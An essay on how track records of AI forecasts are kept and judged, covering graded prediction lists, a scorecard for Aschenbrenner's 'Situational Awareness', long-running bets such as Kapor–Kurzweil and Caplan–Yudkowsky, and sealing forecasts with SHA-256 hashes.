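jessicata, the forum name of the Jessica Taylor who wrote "The AI Timelines Scam", calls her yearly collection a convenience sample. She evaluated 11 predictions about 2025 and found one correct, one partly correct and nine false or mostly false. Eight of those nine had expected too much of AI. The ninth was her own, and it had expected too little. She acknowledges that her sample leans towards people who expect AI to be impressive. Only one of the 11 entries gives a probability, a 60% chance that AI would solve one of mathematics' Millennium Prize problems in 2025.

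Her readers improved the record. One forecaster she had quoted pointed out that his prediction hadn't expired yet and that her list left out the probability he had given it, about 75%. Another reader asked where the date 2035 came from in her entry for a prediction by the research group Forethought, and she replaced the entry.

Grading a single document from beginning to end reduces selection bias. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published "Situational Awareness", a long essay that called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". A scorecard posted two years later graded eight of its predictions. It rated three as on track, one as wrong, and the other four as open or too early to grade. The wrong prediction was that open-source AI would fade. Freely available models were in fact only about three to six months behind the best private ones.

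The scorecard's best feature is that its owner wrote down what would change each verdict. The verdict on open source would go back to "open" if the gap grew to more than about 18 months for two generations of models in a row. A reader still objected that the prediction was a miss but not a clear one, since investors evidently think private models have a lasting advantage. The owner conceded that the margin wasn't huge.

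Two graders disagreed about Aschenbrenner's forecast that annual AI revenue would reach $100 billion by mid-2026. The scorecard's owner thought revenue was well behind, at $60 billion on the most generous count. The AI Prophecy Index (2025), an online ledger of three people's forecasts, graded partly by AI, marks the forecast as confirmed. It counts all the cloud revenue of Microsoft, Google and Amazon, about $270 billion, much of which comes from ordinary storage and computing. Aschenbrenner could have prevented the disagreement by stating in 2024 whose revenue counted.

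The index also calculates hit rates from resolved predictions only, which overstates forecasters' accuracy while many predictions are still open. A prediction that something will happen by 2028 can come true in 2026, but it can't fail until 2028 is over. Suppose someone makes ten such predictions and five will eventually come true. If two do so by the end of 2026, the index will show a hit rate of 100%, which will fall to 50% once all ten have resolved.

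### Platforms and automatic tracking

Forecasting platforms avoid most of these faults because users enter a probability under written rules, and the site stores every revision.

| Record | How forecasts get in | Probabilities | Who grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| State of AI Report | The authors' yearly list | None | The authors |
| Keenable | Only if they failed | Rarely | Keenable, citing others |
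| jessicata | Convenience sample | One of the 11 graded | jessicata, with readers' corrections |
| "Situational Awareness" scorecard | Eight claims from one essay | None | The site's owner, with AI help |
| AI Prophecy Index | Claims by three people | A few | Its editors, with AI help |
| Metaculus | Whenever a user makes one | Always | The platform |

Users of forecasting platforms choose which questions to answer, and many use pseudonyms. The people whose predicted dates influence governments and investors mostly give them in interviews rather than on these platforms.

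Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) proposes tracking those people whether or not they cooperate. AI would compile a database of a public figure's past statements, take a sample, and check factual claims against sources, predictions against events, and promises against what the person did. A browser could then show a warning next to the words of someone with a bad record. Forethought estimates that the tracking would cost between a few cents and hundreds of dollars per person. Sampling from everything someone has said would be much better than collecting their most famous failures.

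For vague claims, Forethought suggests averaging over the plausible readings. If "a few years" has a 40% chance of meaning three years, 40% of meaning five and 20% of meaning seven, and AGI arrives after four, the forecaster gets 60% of the credit. This is sensible when a forecaster won't clarify, but it can't recover a probability they never gave. Forethought also worries that forecasters would protect their scores by saying only boring things or deleting old posts, so it would track both.

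The harder problems in keeping a track record may be social. People with bad scores may attack the tracker, set up rival ones or sue, and readers may not care about the scores. Longterm Wiki's *AI System Reliability Tracking* lists an earlier attempt, PunditTracker, which gave commentators letter grades and has since closed. There is also a conflict of interest when AI companies' models grade the companies' own executives, although Anthropic's Claude did give its CEO, Dario Amodei, an F.

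### What a bet reveals

People who bet against each other have a strong incentive to write clear rules. In August 2026, five people agreed to the *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026). William MacAskill and two others win if inflation-adjusted American output per person rises at least 15% in a year by the end of 2033. Otherwise, the economist Benjamin Moll and one other person win. The rules specify the official data series and measure growth from the previous peak, so that a rebound from a recession doesn't count. They also specify what happens if the result is close, and they never count AI systems as people, even if official statisticians do.

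MacAskill's side put up $60,000 against $240,000, which implies a 20% chance, but this is the price of the bet and not anyone's forecast. MacAskill should be happy with it whether he thinks the chance is 25% or 90%, and Moll whether he thinks it is 15% or zero. The price may also understate what MacAskill's side believes, because winnings are worth less if everyone is getting rich quickly. AGI could arrive without growth that fast, so the bet doesn't directly test anyone's AGI date.

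In a bet on the end of the world, the optimist pays first, because the person predicting it expects nobody to be around to collect afterwards. Caplan (2017) published the terms of his bet with Yudkowsky. Caplan paid $100 at once, and Yudkowsky will owe him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI that nobody controls hasn't ended the world by 1 January 2030. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still alive on the Earth's surface then.

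The economist Scott Sumner asked how the bet differed from a loan. Caplan considered it mainly a bet that real interest rates (rates after inflation) would stay below 5.5%, because at that rate he could have doubled his money in thirteen years without Yudkowsky. The probability of doom implied by the bet therefore depends on the interest rate. At a rate of zero, Yudkowsky would expect to profit only if he thought doom was more than 50% likely. At 2%, the threshold is about 35%, and at 5.5% he would expect to profit even if he thought doom was impossible.

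Yudkowsky also said that the bet didn't necessarily reflect a strong belief. He had lost two large bets in 2016 while Caplan kept winning, so he half-jokingly tried to use Caplan's luck to save the world. Paying in advance also has problems, because a pessimist who sets the money aside to repay it gets no benefit from having it early, and one who spends it may be unable to repay it. Caplan nevertheless reports in *Another End-of-the-World Bet* that he found another taker, Greg Colbourn, whom he paid $250 and who will owe him $500 after inflation. Colbourn also accepted a €10,000 bet about survival to the end of 2027, described in *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*. A bet of that size is more likely than a $100 bet to reflect what he believes.

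The bet between Mitchell Kapor and Ray Kurzweil has much better rules. Kurzweil wins if a computer passes the Turing test by the end of 2029. Under *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002), three judges each hold two-hour text conversations with the computer and with three people. The computer must convince at least two judges that it is human. It must also do at least as well as two of the three people when the judges rank all four participants by how human they seem. Each man chooses one member of the committee that runs the test, and those two members choose the third.

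These rules proved useful in 2014, when a chatbot called Eugene Goostman made headlines for supposedly passing the Turing test. The Daily Dot explained that Kapor owed nothing, because the chatbot's conversations had lasted five minutes. Kurzweil didn't claim victory either. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), he expected a long period of dubious claims. But the rules require at least three trials in each session and leave the committee to decide whether the computer must pass one of them or all.

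Forecasters disagree about whether Kurzweil will win his bet on the Turing test. In October 2025, 525 forecasters answering Barnett's (2020) Metaculus question, *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, gave him an 85% chance. A month later, a copy of the Manifold page *Which AI model will first pass the Longbets version* showed two markets on the same bet, at 52% and 55%. If Kurzweil wins, the result will favour the Metaculus forecast over Manifold's 55% by about 1.5 to one, while a loss will favour the 55% forecast by three to one.

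Some bettors let their opponent judge the outcome. Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* describes a bet that Karnofsky wins, for $5,000, if AI has transformed the world economy by the end of 2044. Caplan decides whether this plausibly happened. Karnofsky must trust Caplan's honesty for two decades, though Caplan would damage a valuable reputation by cheating him. By contrast, Matthew Barnett can appeal to another economist in his bet with Caplan about whether AI can get top grades in Caplan's exams.

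That reputation rests on Caplan's record of winning every bet, which is less informative than it seems. A reader of his blog remarked that anyone could bet ten believers in hyperinflation that it won't come, win all ten bets and have nothing to boast about. Another thought Caplan's real skill was finding people willing to make bad bets. A betting record also leaves out every forecast for which nobody offered acceptable odds. A $100 bet is weak evidence of conviction from someone who would readily spend that much on dinner, and a student with better judgement may be unable to afford it.

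### How to seal a forecast

Someone who has a good reason to keep an estimate private can still prove later what it was. The usual tool is a cryptographic hash, a formula that turns any text into a short fingerprint. The standard version called SHA-256 always produces 64 characters. The same text always gives the same fingerprint, changing one comma gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to work backwards from the fingerprint to the text. The forecaster does the following:

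1. Write the complete entry, with the milestone, probabilities, resolution criteria and judge.
2. Generate at least 32 random characters and add them to the end.
3. Run the whole text through SHA-256.
4. Publish the fingerprint under your own name, somewhere with a date that you can't alter later, and say when you will open the forecast.
5. Keep several exact copies of the text, because one missing space will ruin the match.
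6. On the promised date, publish the text with its random characters, so that anyone can compute the fingerprint and compare.

The random characters prevent guessing. Suppose a rival knows that the sealed text is "My median for AGI is", followed by a month and a year. Without the random characters, a laptop could test all 900 months from 2026 to 2100 in an instant. With 32 random characters, even if drawn only from the digits and the letters a to f, the rival would have to try about 3 × 10³⁸ combinations for each month.

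A matching fingerprint proves that a forecast existed when the forecaster published the fingerprint, but not that it was their only forecast. Someone who knows nothing about AI could publish fingerprints of ten forecasts, one for each year from 2027 to 2036. If AGI arrives in 2031, they could reveal the forecast for that year and never mention the other nine.

A forecaster can seal ten predictions, one for each year of a decade, and reveal only the correct one. Suppose the event happens in that decade, and an expert has a 40% chance of naming the right year while an ignorant person has a 10% chance. If each seals one date, the expert is four times as likely to be right. But an ignorant person who seals all ten dates is certain to have the right one, so a reader who can't rule out nine hidden failures shouldn't treat a correct date as evidence of expertise.

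A public register could stop forecasters from sealing several predictions and opening only the most accurate one. Each person would get one entry per milestone, with the name, milestone and opening date visible and only the probabilities sealed. The register would need its own list of milestones, or people could enter several slightly different definitions of AGI. It would also have to check identities and count an unopened entry as a failure. Forecasters could add sealed revisions as long as they opened all of them together. Anyone who wanted to cheat would then need accomplices willing to have failed predictions recorded under their own names.

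An anonymous panel is better if the public needs the information now. Readers see the spread of estimates at once, as they do with LEAP, and no individual has to defend an unpopular date. But readers can judge only the panel as a whole, and its record may improve because members who were wrong have left. The organisers can prevent this by giving each member a permanent number and publishing all their forecasts under it, although in a small field people may guess who the members are.

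Unlike a hash, a trusted third party can read the forecast and confirm that there is only one, that the criteria make sense, and that the forecaster hasn't told funders something different. But the forecaster has to trust the third party not to leak the estimate, and the third party has to last as long as the forecast. The foundation behind the Kapor–Kurzweil bet runs a public registry called Long Bets. Gwern, in *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity*, complains that the registry's website was effectively unusable for several years and suggests winding it down. A forecaster can guard against a third party failing by publishing the hash and leaving the sealed text with several organisations, since any surviving copy can then be checked against the hash.
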